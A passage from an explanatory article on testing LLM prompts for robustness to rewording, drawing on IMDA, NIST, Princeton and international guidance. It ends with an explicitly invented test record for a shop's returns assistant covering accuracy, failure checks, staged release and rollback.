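IMDA's guide deals with rewording most directly. It recommends test sets that include differently worded prompts and spelling errors, so the results reflect real use. It also recommends repeating tests and looking at the lowest and highest scores as well as the average. When results vary too much between runs, it suggests lowering the temperature, which many current models no longer allow.

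In January 2026, the US agency NIST announced a draft of voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its intended readers include organisations that deploy or develop models. The Princeton comment quotes the draft's warning that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format, although changes in format can cause random or systematic variation. According to the draft, high-stakes assessments may also focus on the best or worst case.

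The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further. They want evaluators to run each task several times, reword the instructions without changing their meaning, and report how much performance changes. In their tests, models often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but failed on reworded instructions. They also found that reliability improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. The newest models in *Humanity's First Exam* were more consistent, so the gap may have narrowed since then.

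In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The report is mainly about measuring what a model can do, so it treats the prompt largely as something to improve and record. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the cases to tune the prompt and keeping 20–30% for the final test, which is close to the shop's split of 200 and 100. It also recommends recording the model version, provider, settings and prompt templates. For risk assessments, it suggests using worst-case statistics instead of average accuracy.

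An evaluator who tunes the prompt separately for each model learns what each model can do at its best, but the shop needs to know how the model responds to customers' messages with the shop's one prompt. For cases like this, the network's guidance recommends keeping the prompt constant when the aim is to test that prompt, and using realistic inputs when the model will serve customers.

### A test record for the returns assistant

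The record below covers one release of the shop's assistant, and all its figures are invented. The shop ran the released prompt and each variant five times on each of the 100 held-out messages. For each failure that must not happen, it wrote 300 different requests and ran each once.

| Item | Limit or plan, set before testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Record everything that could change an answer | Prompt 7, one dated model version at medium reasoning effort, returns policy of November 1 |
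| Average accuracy | Lower end of the 95% interval at least 87% | 93%, with an interval from 89% to 97%. Pass |
| Worst kind of customer message | At least 87% | 92% with typing errors and 89% with an angry tone. Pass |
| Worst variant of the system prompt | No limit, but forbid untested edits | 85% when the policy comes before the example |
| Sampling noise | Report only | Two runs of the same prompt disagree on 4% of messages |
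| Readable decision | Software sends any unreadable reply to an employee | 498 of 500 replies readable, and an employee received the other two. Pass |
| Refund for a stranger's order | None in 300 requests, and the refund tool blocks it | None, so the model attempts it in fewer than about 1% of similar requests. Pass |
| Offer outside the policy | None in 300 requests | One reply promised a free replacement. Fail |
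| Retest after the fix | None in 300 new requests | None, now that a template states what the shop offers. Pass |
| Regression set | No earlier failure returns | None of 60 returned. Pass |
| Expensive orders | An employee decides if errors would cost more than the assistant saves | With 7% of decisions wrong, this applies to errors that cost more than $75 |
| Release | In stages | Employees approve every decision for two weeks, then the assistant decides 10% of requests alone for four weeks |
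| Withdrawal | Return to prompt 6 after any refund for a stranger's order, or if more than 13% of the decisions that employees check are wrong | Prompt 6 remains ready to use |
| Next test | After any change to the prompt, model, tools or policy, and otherwise every month | Add new customer messages each time |
| Approval | Two people, and the software rejects a prompt without both approvals | The returns manager and a developer approved it |
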